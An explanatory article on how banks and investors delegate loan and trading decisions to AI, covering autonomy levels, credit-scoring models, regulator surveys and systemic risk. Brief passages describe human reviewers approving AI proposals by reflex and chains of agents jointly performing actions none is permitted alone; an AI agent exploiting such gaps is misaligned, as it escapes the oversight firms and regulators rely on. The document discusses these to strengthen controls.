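# Delegating loan and investment decisions to AI, and the risk that markets become too complex to understand

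## What does it mean to delegate a financial decision to AI?

Delegating a financial decision to AI means letting an AI system's output determine who gets credit, or what an investor buys and sells, while people review the result only in part, only afterwards, or not at all. An AI system is software that learns from data how to predict, write or act, rather than only following rules people wrote. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing an order or moving money, rather than only giving advice. Banks, lenders and investment firms use both. These firms' decisions affect many people besides the borrower and the investor, because they supply the rest of the economy with credit and payments.

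### One loan application and one sell order

Suppose a plumber asks a bank for $15,000 to replace a van. A loan officer could read her accounts, call her about a bad month, and then decide. The bank could instead use a fixed rule that refuses anyone whose debt repayments would exceed 40% of income. A computer can apply that rule, but it only does the arithmetic, using a limit chosen by whoever wrote the rule.

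A learned model uses records of past loans to find which characteristics of borrowers were associated with failing to repay, and how strongly. It then estimates the plumber's probability of default, which is the chance that she fails to repay within a set period. People choose the past loans, the definition of default and the cut-off above which the bank refuses, but the software calculates the weight on each characteristic. An AI agent can also do the surrounding work, such as fetching the credit file, checking the income, asking for a missing document, setting the interest rate and sending the offer. Staff still decide the agent's goal, what it may access or change, and which cases it must pass to a person.

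The decision to sell shares can be delegated in similar stages. Say a pension fund holds 200,000 shares in an airline. With no delegation, a human trader decides whether to sell, when, and at what price. Under a fixed rule that the trader chose beforehand, a computer sells 10,000 shares every half hour, or sells everything if the price drops below $45. A learned model might forecast the price over the next hour and leave the trader to act on it. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, describe an agent that would also watch the market continuously, change its strategy as conditions changed, coordinate with other trading agents and keep to risk limits, while pursuing objectives that human managers had set.

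People still decide something in every version, but their decisions become less directly about individual cases like the plumber and the airline shares. At first they decide the case itself, then the rule, then the training data and the cut-off, and finally a goal and a set of permissions.

### Degrees of delegation

How much of a financial decision a person still makes depends partly on how the institution uses the AI. A bank can weigh a model's score alongside other evidence or approve and reject loans on the score alone.

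| Degree | The loan application | The sell order | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system advises | It summarises the file and suggests terms | It suggests a sale | Makes the decision |
| The system decides, with review | It prepares an approval or refusal | It prepares the order | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| The system decides, with an override | It approves and refuses, and passes odd cases to staff | It sends orders, and asks for help when a warning trigger goes off | Steps in on request, or when something looks wrong |
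| The system acts alone | It approves, refuses and prices within set limits | It trades and adapts within set limits | Sets the limits and hears about the outcome afterwards |

Researchers divide this scale slightly differently. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, uses four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft, also use five levels, and ask who or what takes over when the system cannot continue. A person stays in charge of a loan agent that gathers the credit record and fills in the application but pauses before each entry into the bank's systems. A system that closes low-risk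 alerts about suspicious trades and escalates the rest depends on that handoff working. A card-fraud model that declines a payment within milliseconds has nobody to hand over to, so it needs hard limits and a safe state to fall back to.

The line between review and override is less clear in practice than on paper. Someone who has seen two hundred sensible recommendations in a row tends to stop reading them. Hsu and colleagues would therefore classify a system by its approval log. They would count it as reviewed if reviewers take their time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If reviewers accept by reflex, the system belongs one level up, regardless of its settings. In their draft, they also suggest slipping harmless but wrong proposals into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

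Hsu and colleagues therefore conclude that a well-built system acting alone may be safer than one whose human backup has stopped paying attention, which challenges the assumption that a human in the loop ensures safety. They draw on research into automation in general and into drivers who must take back control from an automated car. It is still unclear how far this research applies to loan officers, though it is hard to see why they would be immune to the same lapses in attention.

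### Why authority matters more than sophistication

The same model can be harmless or dangerous, depending on the job it is given. Han compares a credit agent that only summarises an applicant's file with an identical agent that can refuse the loan. The bank must later be able to explain and defend what the second agent did, so it needs records that the first did not have to produce.

The risk of delegating an action depends as much on the harm it can do, and whether that harm can be undone, as on who approves it. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, ranging from reading records to messaging customers, moving funds and creating further agents. On this scale, an unsupervised agent that can only read records carries less risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, unless the records are very sensitive. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026)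 likewise separates who must authorise an action, which the organisation decides, from whether it can be undone, which depends on the action itself. For example, a wire transfer is just as hard to recover if three managers approved it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that firms should delegate more only where people can verify the decision, reverse it and limit the damage, relative to what is at stake. Blocking a bank card does well on all three, because a customer blocked by mistake will complain and the bank can lift the block. Refusing a mortgage is hard to verify, because the bank never sees whether the applicant would have repaid.

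Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, writes the point as a formula. Let *D* be what an agent recommends, *A* its autonomy, and *S* the ability of staff or regulators to see what it is doing and intervene. The trade that reaches the market is then

*q* = Λ(*D*; *A*, *S*),

where Λ stands for all the approval rules, limits and checks between recommendation and execution. Two agents with the same *D* can have very different *q*: one sells in a millisecond, the other after lunch and half as much. Gong has not fitted this framework to market data, so it organises the problem without measuring it.

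Sophistication matters again when agents work together. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it. Together, they can do something that none of them is permitted to do alone. A bank that checks each agent's permissions separately would miss this.

### From scorecards to agents

Consumer lenders began delegating judgement to simple models long before AI agents. Credit scorecards, which add up points for a few borrower characteristics, spread through American lending from the late 1950s. A clerk with a scorecard could process applications that had once needed an experienced loan officer.

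Trading later went through a similar change. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, described it in a speech, *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability* (2024). At first computers gave traders prices and forecasts. Then they guided the traders' actions and sped them up. Eventually algorithms bought and sold by themselves, following programmers' instructions. Hsu argued that AI appears to be on the same path, and that the harm from weak controls rises steeply at each step.

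In Gong's account, older trading algorithms automated rules, whereas machine learning models automated predictions of default, fraud and price volatility. People still had to decide how to use those predictions. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) notes that some lenders use gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds together many small branching models, to screen applicants, score them and set prices. Language models then let firms use company filings, news and earnings calls as inputs. BloombergGPT, a model trained for financial text, dates from 2023.

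Agents combine these pieces, so one system can read the news, make the forecast, choose the trade and send the order. The older methods are still in use, and a single firm may run all of them at once. Full autonomy is still rare. In a UK survey from October 2026, 80% of respondents reported agents that support human decisions and 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

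### How trouble spreads through the financial system

*The Mills Review*, published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), argues that as firms move from AI systems that recommend to AI systems that act, risk shifts from harm inside one firm towards harm to the whole financial system.

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lend the money for years to people buying houses and firms buying machines. They also run the payments that deliver wages. Markets let companies and governments raise money from savers, let investors sell when they need cash, and put a price on risk. Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system stops providing these services. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, a bank for central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB, which coordinates financial regulators)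 defined it in two parts in their *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). Damage to all or part of the financial system must disrupt financial services, and the disruption must be able to seriously hurt the real economy, meaning production, jobs and spending. A fall in share prices does not meet this definition by itself, even if it makes millions of people poorer, but it does if it leaves banks too weak to lend.

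Losses can spread through forced sales. For example, a fund might own $100 million of bonds and owe $90 million to a lender that requires the debt to stay at or below 90% of the bonds' value. If bond prices fall by 2%, the bonds are worth $98 million and the fund has $8 million of its own money left. Under the 90% limit, that $8 million can support only $80 million of bonds, so the fund must sell $18 million, nearly a fifth of its holdings, to repay debt. Those sales lower the price further for other holders of the same bonds, some of whom have also borrowed and may have to sell in turn.

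A bank can also lose its funding. It cannot quickly call back money it has lent for twenty-five years, so even a bank with good assets can run out of cash if its depositors all withdraw at once or other banks refuse to renew overnight loans. This often starts with a loss of confidence. When nobody is sure what a bank's assets are worth, it makes sense for each depositor to try to withdraw first, even though the resulting rush is ruinous for the bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2023) describes how market participants became unwilling to engage even in routine transactions at the height of the 2007–2009 crisis. It also lists two other sources of financial instability: a failing firm can impose crippling losses on its creditors, and a market can stop because the systems it runs on break down.

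Losses that hit many small participants at once can be enough to cause this, even if no giant bank fails. Distress at large firms was not central to the market turmoil of spring 2020. It can also happen without anyone being reckless. The IMF, BIS and FSB point out that each institution has a reason to manage its own risk and return, but not necessarily the effects of its choices on everyone else. The fund in the example did exactly what its lender asked. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee applied the same reasoning to AI agents. According to Business Quarter, the committee warned that agents could speed up the flight of deposits and investments even if every one worked as intended.

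### Opaque models and opaque markets

People who worry that AI will make finance incomprehensible may mean either of two problems. One is model opacity, where people can't say why a particular model gave the output it did. A bank chief executive told Hsu his team had found that, by using an AI algorithm, the bank could safely lend to a significant portion of the people its usual methods had refused a credit card. But nobody could easily explain the algorithm's decisions. Buying a model from outside can add to the problem. The Bank of England reported that around half of respondents to a 2024 survey of UK financial firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used.

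Market opacity means being unable to explain why a market as a whole moved or predict how it would respond to a change. It can arise even without sophisticated software. Suppose three hundred funds each follow a simple rule to sell everything if the price falls a set percentage from its peak, with one fund choosing 3%, another 5% and another 12%. Anyone can explain a single sale, but whether a 3% dip stops there or becomes a 20% crash depends on how many funds use each threshold, how much they hold and how many buyers turn up, and no one has all that information. Economists have studied such markets in theory for decades, and Gong cites research in which interactions between traders with differing expectations are enough to cause bubbles and crashes.

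Regulators can sometimes predict how a market will behave even when nobody can interpret the models trading in it. Suppose every fund picks its bonds with an uninterpretable neural network, but regulators know that most of the funds have borrowed nine-tenths of their money and bought the same bonds. The regulators could still estimate roughly what a 2% fall in prices would set off, because the size of the forced sales doesn't depend on why the funds bought the bonds. In this case, data on debts and holdings would help regulators far more than better explanations of each model.

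Handing financial decisions to AI therefore raises two questions. The first is whether individual decisions are sound and the people they affect can find out the reasons for them. The second is whether the financial system as a whole, with all its lenders, traders and software, stays stable and governable. Answering one does not settle the other. For example, a bank could give the plumber a true and complete reason for refusing her loan in the same week that fifty other lenders, each with an equally good reason, stopped lending to plumbers.

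## How does an AI system decide on a loan application?

A bank that uses a learned model trains it and chooses the cut-off before the plumber applies. Once she applies, the software only has to calculate her probability of default and compare it with the cut-off. If she passes, the bank's pricing rules set an interest rate and a maximum amount. Doubtful cases go to a person. Afterwards the bank tracks who repays, to check that the model still works.

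### Learning from past loans

The bank first has to define default. It might count any loan with three missed monthly payments within a year, or only loans it has given up on collecting. Next it builds a table with one row per past loan, recording what it knew on the day of the decision and whether the loan later defaulted. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, an American online lender. The fields include the loan amount and purpose, and the applicant's debts relative to income, credit score, years in work and location. The study leaves out interest rates and repayment records because those exist only for loans already made. A model that relied on them would do well in testing but would lack that information for new applicants.

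During training, the software adjusts the model until its predicted probabilities closely fit the recorded outcomes. The bank keeps some loans out of training and tests the model on those, because a flexible model can fit its training examples without capturing a pattern that holds for other borrowers.

### Scorecards, trees and neural networks

The points in a scorecard usually come from logistic regression, which assumes that

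ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ,

where *p* is the probability of default, each *x* is a characteristic of the borrower and each *b* is a weight that the software estimates from past loans. Because the terms simply add up, an uneven income costs the plumber the same number of points whether she has six months of savings or none. An analyst can add a special term for "uneven income and no savings", but has to think of it first.

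A gradient-boosted tree model finds such combinations without that help. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is uneven and, if so, whether savings cover two months of bills. The first tree makes a rough prediction, and each later tree corrects some of the remaining errors, often over hundreds of trees. Uneven income can then count heavily against an applicant without savings but hardly at all against one who has plenty.

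A neural network passes an applicant's characteristics through layers of weighted sums, applying a simple non-linear function after each layer. Training adjusts all the weights together. The network can work on raw sequences, such as two years of bank transactions, which an analyst would normally have to summarise for a tree model. The quantities it calculates between input and output rarely match anything a loan officer has a name for.

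Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared all three types on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Given a random pair of borrowers, one who defaulted and one who repaid, logistic regression rated the defaulter as the higher risk about 73% of the time and the neural network about 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. This measure is called the AUC, and lenders usually write it as a decimal, such as 0.73 or 0.79.

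Decades of comparisons have often found gradient boosting, rather than neural networks, to be the strongest machine learning method, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), which tests 33 methods on 14 sets of default data. The study also covers a newer method, the tabular foundation model. Developers train the model in advance on a large collection of other tables, and the lender then supplies its own past loans as examples to predict from.

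Banks' choices largely follow the older comparisons. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that the European Central Bank (ECB) held with 13 banks. These banks mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring and used neural networks mostly to detect fraud. Many ran new models alongside their old tools, partly because the old ones were easier to explain.

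### From a probability to an offer

Take a $10,000 loan for one year. The lender earns $1,200 in interest if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 if she defaults. Either way, it pays $400 to fund the loan. If *p* is the probability of default, then

expected profit = 1,200 × (1 − *p*) − 6,000 × *p* − 400 = 800 − 7,200*p*.

This is zero when *p* is 800/7,200, or 11.1%, so a lender that cares only about expected profit refuses anyone above that.

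Suppose a scorecard estimates that an applicant has a 12% chance of default. The lender would expect to lose $64 on the loan, so it refuses. If the lender instead uses a learned model that estimates 8% for the same applicant, it expects a profit of $224 and approves the loan. The lender can't tell from one loan which estimate was better, because the applicant will either repay or default. But among 1,000 similar borrowers, it would see about 80 defaults if the learned model is right and about 120 if the scorecard is.

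Lenders therefore need to check a model's calibration as well as how it ranks borrowers. If a model is well calibrated, about eight in every hundred borrowers with an estimated risk of 8% default. A model that halved everyone's true probability of default would have the same AUC as a perfect one, but the lender would approve people with a true risk of up to 22% and lose almost $800 on average on each of the riskiest.

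The lender can also change the offer. At a 12% probability of default, it breaks even by charging about $1,273 in interest, so it could offer the loan at 13% and expect a small profit. But a higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, and the safest applicants may go elsewhere, so the probability of default may rise above 12%. Lending $5,000 instead halves every dollar amount in the example and doesn't change the break-even point. The smaller loan may still help, because smaller repayments are easier to keep up.

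Since estimates near the cut-off could easily fall on the wrong side, a lender might send applicants with estimates between 10% and 13% to a loan officer, whose judgement may not be better than the model's. Loan size also affects whether a person makes the decision. In the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), banks reported that they often automated small retail loans and otherwise used AI to support human decisions. They meant different things by a "human in the loop", and for some it meant only that an employee would explain the decision if the customer asked.

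### Lenders never see how refused applicants would have done

If the learned model is wrong about the applicant at 8%, the lender will eventually find out, because too many borrowers like her will default. But if the scorecard wrongly rejects her, the lender never learns whether she would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the term to 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues on bail decisions, where courts likewise see outcomes only for the defendants they release.

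The gap in repayment data can be very large. *Hidden Tails* counts 390,644 applications and 53,367 loans in the LendingClub records. None of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660 got a loan. A model trained on these records can still estimate the probability that someone with a score of 620 will repay, but only by extending a pattern from people with higher scores. If the lender rejects her because of that estimate, the next model will have the same gap in its data.

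Records of the loans a lender did make can also mislead a model. Suppose loan officers approve weak-looking applicants only after a reassuring phone call. The records will show weak-looking borrowers repaying well, and a model with no information about the calls will underestimate the risk of lending to similar applicants in the future.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, measured how much this bias can distort a lender's view of its own model. In their simulation, a test on previously accepted borrowers suggested that 1.4% of the people the model approved would default. Among new applicants, 21% of those it approved did. They then used data from Monedo, an online lender that had approved a sample of loans at random, which showed how a cross-section of all applicants repaid. Testing only on accepted borrowers gave an AUC that was off by about 0.12. That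 is twice the gap Alcarva found between logistic regression and a neural network, so a biased test could easily lead a lender to choose the wrong model.

Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error to about 0.01 by including refused applicants in the test and averaging over their possible outcomes, using existing scores as a starting guess. Adding guessed outcomes to the training data helped less. Their best method raised the AUC from 0.80 to 0.82 and cut the default rate among approved borrowers from about 24% to 22%. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter lowered the AUC to 0.67.

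Statistical corrections have a more basic limit. One standard method needs a characteristic that predicts repayment but had no influence of its own on the lender's decision. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) argues that a competent lender uses everything that predicts repayment, so no such characteristic is left. He reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a second, much larger case, and found no usable characteristic in either.

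A lender can instead pay for the missing information by approving some applicants it would normally refuse. In the example above, a borrower with a 20% probability of default brings an expected loss of $640, so 100 test loans would cost about $64,000. The lender can also find out whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. Upstart, an American company whose models are used by more than 100 banks and credit unions, did this at the end of 2025. Its *2025 Annual Report* describes matching past applicants to similar loans they took from other lenders. The company reports that accuracy improved over 100 times as much on loans it had not previously won as on loans it had, though it doesn't give the underlying figures. This method provides no data on people whom every lender refused.

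### When the economy changes

Even a well-tested model reflects the years its data came from. Drift is the growing mismatch between those data and current conditions. The mix of applicants may change, or the same kind of applicant may become riskier. If a building slump raises the true default rate among plumbers from 8% to 12%, each loan in the example goes from an expected profit of $224 to an expected loss of $64, but the model still predicts 8%.

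On a one-year loan, the lender won't know for a year whether the borrower will repay in full. In the meantime it can watch for missed first payments, unusual applications or a sudden change in the share it approves. None of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops let a model keep learning after deployment, because they wanted it to stay stable and auditable. Their staff therefore have to notice drift and retrain the model.

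Upstart's models respond to economic signals, and they can overreact. In the third quarter of 2025 they cut approvals and raised interest rates, and the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, as Upstart (2025) told investors. On more than two million applications, that meant some 66,000 fewer loans than the earlier rate would have produced. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) quotes the chief executive, Dave Girouard, admitting that the model was "overreacting", though he argued that this was better than reacting too little. The chief technology officer, Paul Gu, blamed real volatility in the economy, but also the model's design and chance variation in its data. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies found the explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market. The episode shows that even the people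 who built a model can find it hard to separate a real change in the economy from noise.

### What language models and agents add

None of the banks in the ECB workshops used generative AI for credit scoring. They cited development time, cost and doubts about its trustworthiness. In lending, banks mostly use language models for the paperwork around the score, especially for company loans, where applications can run to hundreds of pages.

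*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that checks corporate loan files against the bank's lending policy. A language model first turned the policy's 90 paragraphs into 36 rules that the bank's experts could inspect. It then compared each loan file with each rule and marked the result as compliant, non-compliant, a formal exception, missing information or a case for manual review. Across 11 real applications, it identified 11 of 13 known exceptions and found others that staff had overlooked. It missed one because the file listed conditions from an earlier loan and the model failed to determine which loan they belonged to. It also raised false alarms, but Voboril did not count them all, so it is unclear how much checking time the tool would save.

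Customers Bank in Pennsylvania plans to hand more of the process to AI, which would collect documents, draft credit memos, prepare legal papers and monitor collateral after the loan closes, Retail Banker International reports. The bank's pilot closed commercial loans in seven days, compared with the usual 30 to 60, according to PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026). It will take longer to find out whether the loans were good ones.

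Some lenders already let software make the decision, but mainly for consumer loans and with numerical models. Upstart reports that more than 90% of the loans on its platform are fully automated, with no human intervention on its side.

DBS, Singapore's largest bank, uses AI agents to draft credit memos, the documents its staff use to request approval for corporate loans. Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own* describes a chain of 70 to 80 agents that drafts each memo from the company's annual report, accounts and news coverage, along with the bank's own notes. The relationship manager, who looks after the client, questions the draft through a chat window and asks for supporting evidence. A credit manager then reviews it and makes the final decision, according to an interview with the bank's chief executive in The Business Times. finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out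 Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* reports that, after a pilot with 150 employees, DBS began extending the system to about 1,500 and aimed to cut the time they spend on memos and related work by at least 30%.

DBS limits how many steps a chain of agents can take and adds checks between stages. Nimish Panchmatia, its chief data and transformation officer, told Computer Weekly that agents' capabilities were advancing about five times as fast as the means of controlling them, and that the bank would not let agents act autonomously until that gap closed. The agents still influence the decision by choosing what goes into the draft memo. A credit manager can catch a wrong figure by checking it against the accounts, but may never notice that the draft left out a lawsuit.

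## How much has been delegated so far, and why?

Financial firms have so far delegated many routine operational decisions to AI, but few decisions about whom to lend to or what to trade. Much of the best evidence is British, because the Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed firms four times since 2019. Those surveys count firms and AI systems, so their headline figures don't measure how many loans or trades AI decides.

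### What the British surveys measured

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the FCA that 118 firms answered, found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. Firms described 24% of the partly automated uses as semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions itself but was designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. The survey defined AI so broadly that some firms included linear models, which are close relatives of the old scorecard.

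The survey counted each AI use once, however many decisions it made. Suppose a bank has 99 tools for drafting and searching documents, and one model that approves or refuses every credit card application without review. The bank would report that 1% of its AI uses are fully autonomous, even though it has delegated all its credit card decisions. The share of firms that use AI is an even poorer measure of how much lending has been delegated. The most common applications were improving internal processes (41% of firms), cybersecurity (37%) and fraud detection (33%), and firms rated 62% of their AI uses as having low materiality, meaning little impact on the business.

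The regulators published a new edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 of the 196 firms that responded completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that responded | 118 | 196 (105 in full) |
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
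| AI systems used in operations and IT | 22% | 31% |
| AI systems rated high materiality | 16% | 7% |
| Most autonomous category | 2% of AI uses | 2% of firms |

The two figures of 2% measure different things. The 2026 figure is the share of firms, about two out of 105, with at least one agent that could start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement. Many more firms had agents with narrower powers: 80% had agents that supported human decisions, 46% had agents that acted within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Firms could report more than one kind.

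Firms used more AI systems for important work even though the share of systems classed as high-materiality fell from 16% to 7%, Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. The total number of systems must therefore have more than doubled, partly because more firms responded. Generative AI made up 56% of all systems in 2026. Ten firms accounted for 43% of the total, while almost half of firms had ten systems or fewer. The regulators warned against direct comparison with earlier years because the respondents and the scope had changed.

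### Which decisions firms have handed over

The Bank of England judged in April 2025 that the use of AI to manage credit risk was still "in its infancy" overall, although some lenders used boosted trees. Insurers were further ahead and widely used AI models to set prices and decide whom to cover. Specialist lenders can automate far more than average. Upstart's lending platform, for example, is almost fully automated.

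At most 9% of respondents to the 2026 survey were using agents, or expected to within the coming year, for sensitive activities such as approving customer outcomes, executing trades or initiating payments. Automated lending may be more common than this suggests, because a bank whose tree model approves credit cards by itself might not think of the model as an agent.

Trading firms have long let computers place orders under rules that people wrote. The Bank of England found in 2025 that these firms also used decision trees to improve the forecasts used in their strategies, but that autonomous AI trading models did not appear to be widely used. The Bank also cited an IMF finding that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms related to AI, though patents indicate what firms are researching rather than what they let AI do. *UK financial firms hold back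 on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) also describes autonomous trading as limited. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater still do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times.

Fund managers mostly use AI for research. The IMF report describes them using generative AI to search social media and other sources for relationships that might suggest a new investment strategy. What they find can influence what a fund buys without giving the software authority to buy it.

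According to the FCA's *AI consumer research*, 16% of consumers use AI to support their personal finances. "Support" could cover anything from asking a chatbot to explain a pension to following its advice on shares. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, expected consumer-facing agents to arrive "in earnest" in early 2026, as reported in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

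Software already blocks suspicious card transactions by itself, but few firms in the 2026 survey planned to let an AI agent start a payment.

### Evidence from other countries

American evidence is less precise. In spring 2026 the OCC said that banks may extend generative and agentic AI to material financial decisions, which is a possible next step rather than a description of current use. In July, PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026) measured how common pilots are, but a bank can run a pilot without giving an agent any authority over money. The custody bank BNY has deployed hundreds of "digital employees" in its workflows, according to CIO Dive, but that figure doesn't show how many of them can make significant decisions.

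In May 2024, the ECB said financial companies in the euro area were "in the early stages" of adopting AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI's use in finance may need new rules, ECB says* (2024). The ECB's later workshops give more detail but covered only 13 banks.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) describes AI as rapidly becoming a central part of the global financial system. But firms have deployed it mainly in internal operations, and newer financial technology companies are ahead of established institutions, according to the SME Finance Forum's summary of the report (2026). Firms in advanced economies are nearly seven times as likely as those in emerging economies to have reached the Cambridge survey's "transforming" stage of AI use, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial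 services*.

Forecasts and surveys can differ widely because people define "agent" differently. The Star reported that the research firm Gartner predicted 40% of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026, yet 80% of full respondents to the British survey already had them in October. The British sample may be unusually advanced, or its respondents may have counted coding assistants that Gartner would not. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) recommends scepticism about adoption claims in general, since firms have neither a clear definition nor a good way to measure the return.

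### The Bank of England's assessment in March 2026

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* reports little evidence that firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. The committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, saw little sign of it in core decisions about credit, insurance, trading and investment. Advanced AI here means complex deep learning, generative AI and agents, so the finding doesn't cover the boosted trees that some lenders already use, which the Bank treats as an established technique.

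The committee also warned that the risk was likely to grow, perhaps quickly. A main reason firms held back was that they judged advanced AI too hard to interpret and predict, and thought using it for important decisions would risk more than it gained. Better technology could change that judgement. If many firms are waiting for the same improvement, they could all start delegating at about the same time, so a slow start is weak evidence that later adoption will be slow.

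By November the committee had become more worried about AI agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that agents had become more sophisticated and that recent incidents had shown how hard they are to control. It describes cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability. But the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited, Business Quarter reported.

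### Why firms delegate

Saving money is the best-documented motive. In the Cambridge survey, 73% of financial firms expected AI to make them more efficient by 2030, more than expected any other benefit. In a Lloyds survey of more than 100 senior leaders at British institutions, 59% said AI had already improved productivity, up from 32% in 2024, according to FF News' *UK Financial Institutions Double Down on AI as Productivity Surges* (2026). These are managers' own assessments, and the Cambridge researchers found that the effect on profits was uneven.

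The saving matters most for small decisions. The earlier $10,000 loan to a borrower with an 8% probability of default has an expected profit of $224. If a loan officer spends an hour on it at a cost of $60, the lender still expects to make $164. On a $2,000 loan with the same terms and risk, the expected profit before review is only about $45, so an hour of review turns it into an expected loss of about $15. The lender has to automate the decision, charge more or stop making loans that small. This helps explain why banks at the ECB workshops often automated small retail loans but kept people involved in larger ones.

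Firms also delegate to act faster. Customers Bank's pilot suggests that AI can shorten the paperwork for commercial loans. Speed doesn't necessarily win customers, though a business that needs money now may well accept the first good offer. The advantage is clearer in trading, where the first to buy a briefly underpriced share gets the bargain. Rusu, at the FCA, also sees speed as a main source of new risk, because an agent can do a lot before anyone steps in.

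A lender may also adopt AI in the hope of predicting defaults better, which can put pressure on its rivals to do the same. Suppose a lender's scorecard gives 100 applicants the same 10% probability of default. On the terms of the $10,000 loan, the lender expects to earn $80 from each, or $8,000 in total. A rival with a better model correctly identifies half of them as having a 5% risk and the other half 15%. It offers the safer half a lower interest rate, and they all accept. The first lender is left with the riskier 50, whom its scorecard still rates at 10%. The expected result is now a loss of $280 on each, or $14,000 in total, but the lender may not discover this until borrowers default. It then has good reason to buy a better model, even if it dislikes the technology.

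This argument rests on how competition works, not on evidence of why firms have adopted AI. The adoption figures fit it, but they would look much the same if each firm had bought AI without considering its rivals. The British government is also encouraging firms to adopt AI, and its *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* presents the technology as a way to raise productivity and improve decisions.

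Competition can also lead firms to delegate more than is good for the financial system. A trading firm keeps the extra profit from a faster agent, but if such agents make sharp price moves more likely, the harm falls on everyone who uses the market. In March, the Financial Policy Committee raised this possibility and a similar one in payments, where agents might increase fraud. It asked the Bank and the FCA to study both, but regulators have not yet measured any harm.

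A firm that delegates a decision to AI may lose the ability to make that decision without it. A bank that automates small business loans needs fewer junior loan officers, so ten years later it has fewer experienced ones. Returning to human judgement would then mean hiring and training people while applications pile up. The evidence for this is indirect. Wraight reports that only 24% of respondents to the 2026 survey had deep knowledge of the AI systems they got from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. A firm can lack that knowledge and still employ good loan officers, but a firm that loses both can't repair the system or replace it with people.

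Automation can also weaken the case for human review. According to the Cambridge report quoted in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, "traditional manual oversight" is poorly suited to AI in finance, partly because errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated. A bank could respond by slowing the system to a pace people can check, or it could decide that only more software can keep up, which would leave people with even less to do.

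### What slows delegation

Old computer systems and poor data are the most ordinary obstacles. In the Cambridge survey, 40% of financial firms named the availability and quality of data as a problem, compared with 66% of the companies selling them AI. The sellers may see more of these problems because they have to make new models work with banks' existing records. In the 2026 British survey, 40% of respondents named information security and operational resilience as a major constraint on using AI from outside suppliers, and 34% named limited transparency.

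Liability is harder to resolve with better technology. If an agent sends a customer's savings to the wrong account, the bank, the agent's developer and the customer who gave it permission could each blame the others. In November the Financial Policy Committee said accountability, liability and compensation for such transactions were unresolved, according to Business Quarter. Senior managers also have reason to be cautious, because the FCA has said it will hold them responsible for wrongdoing under existing rules.

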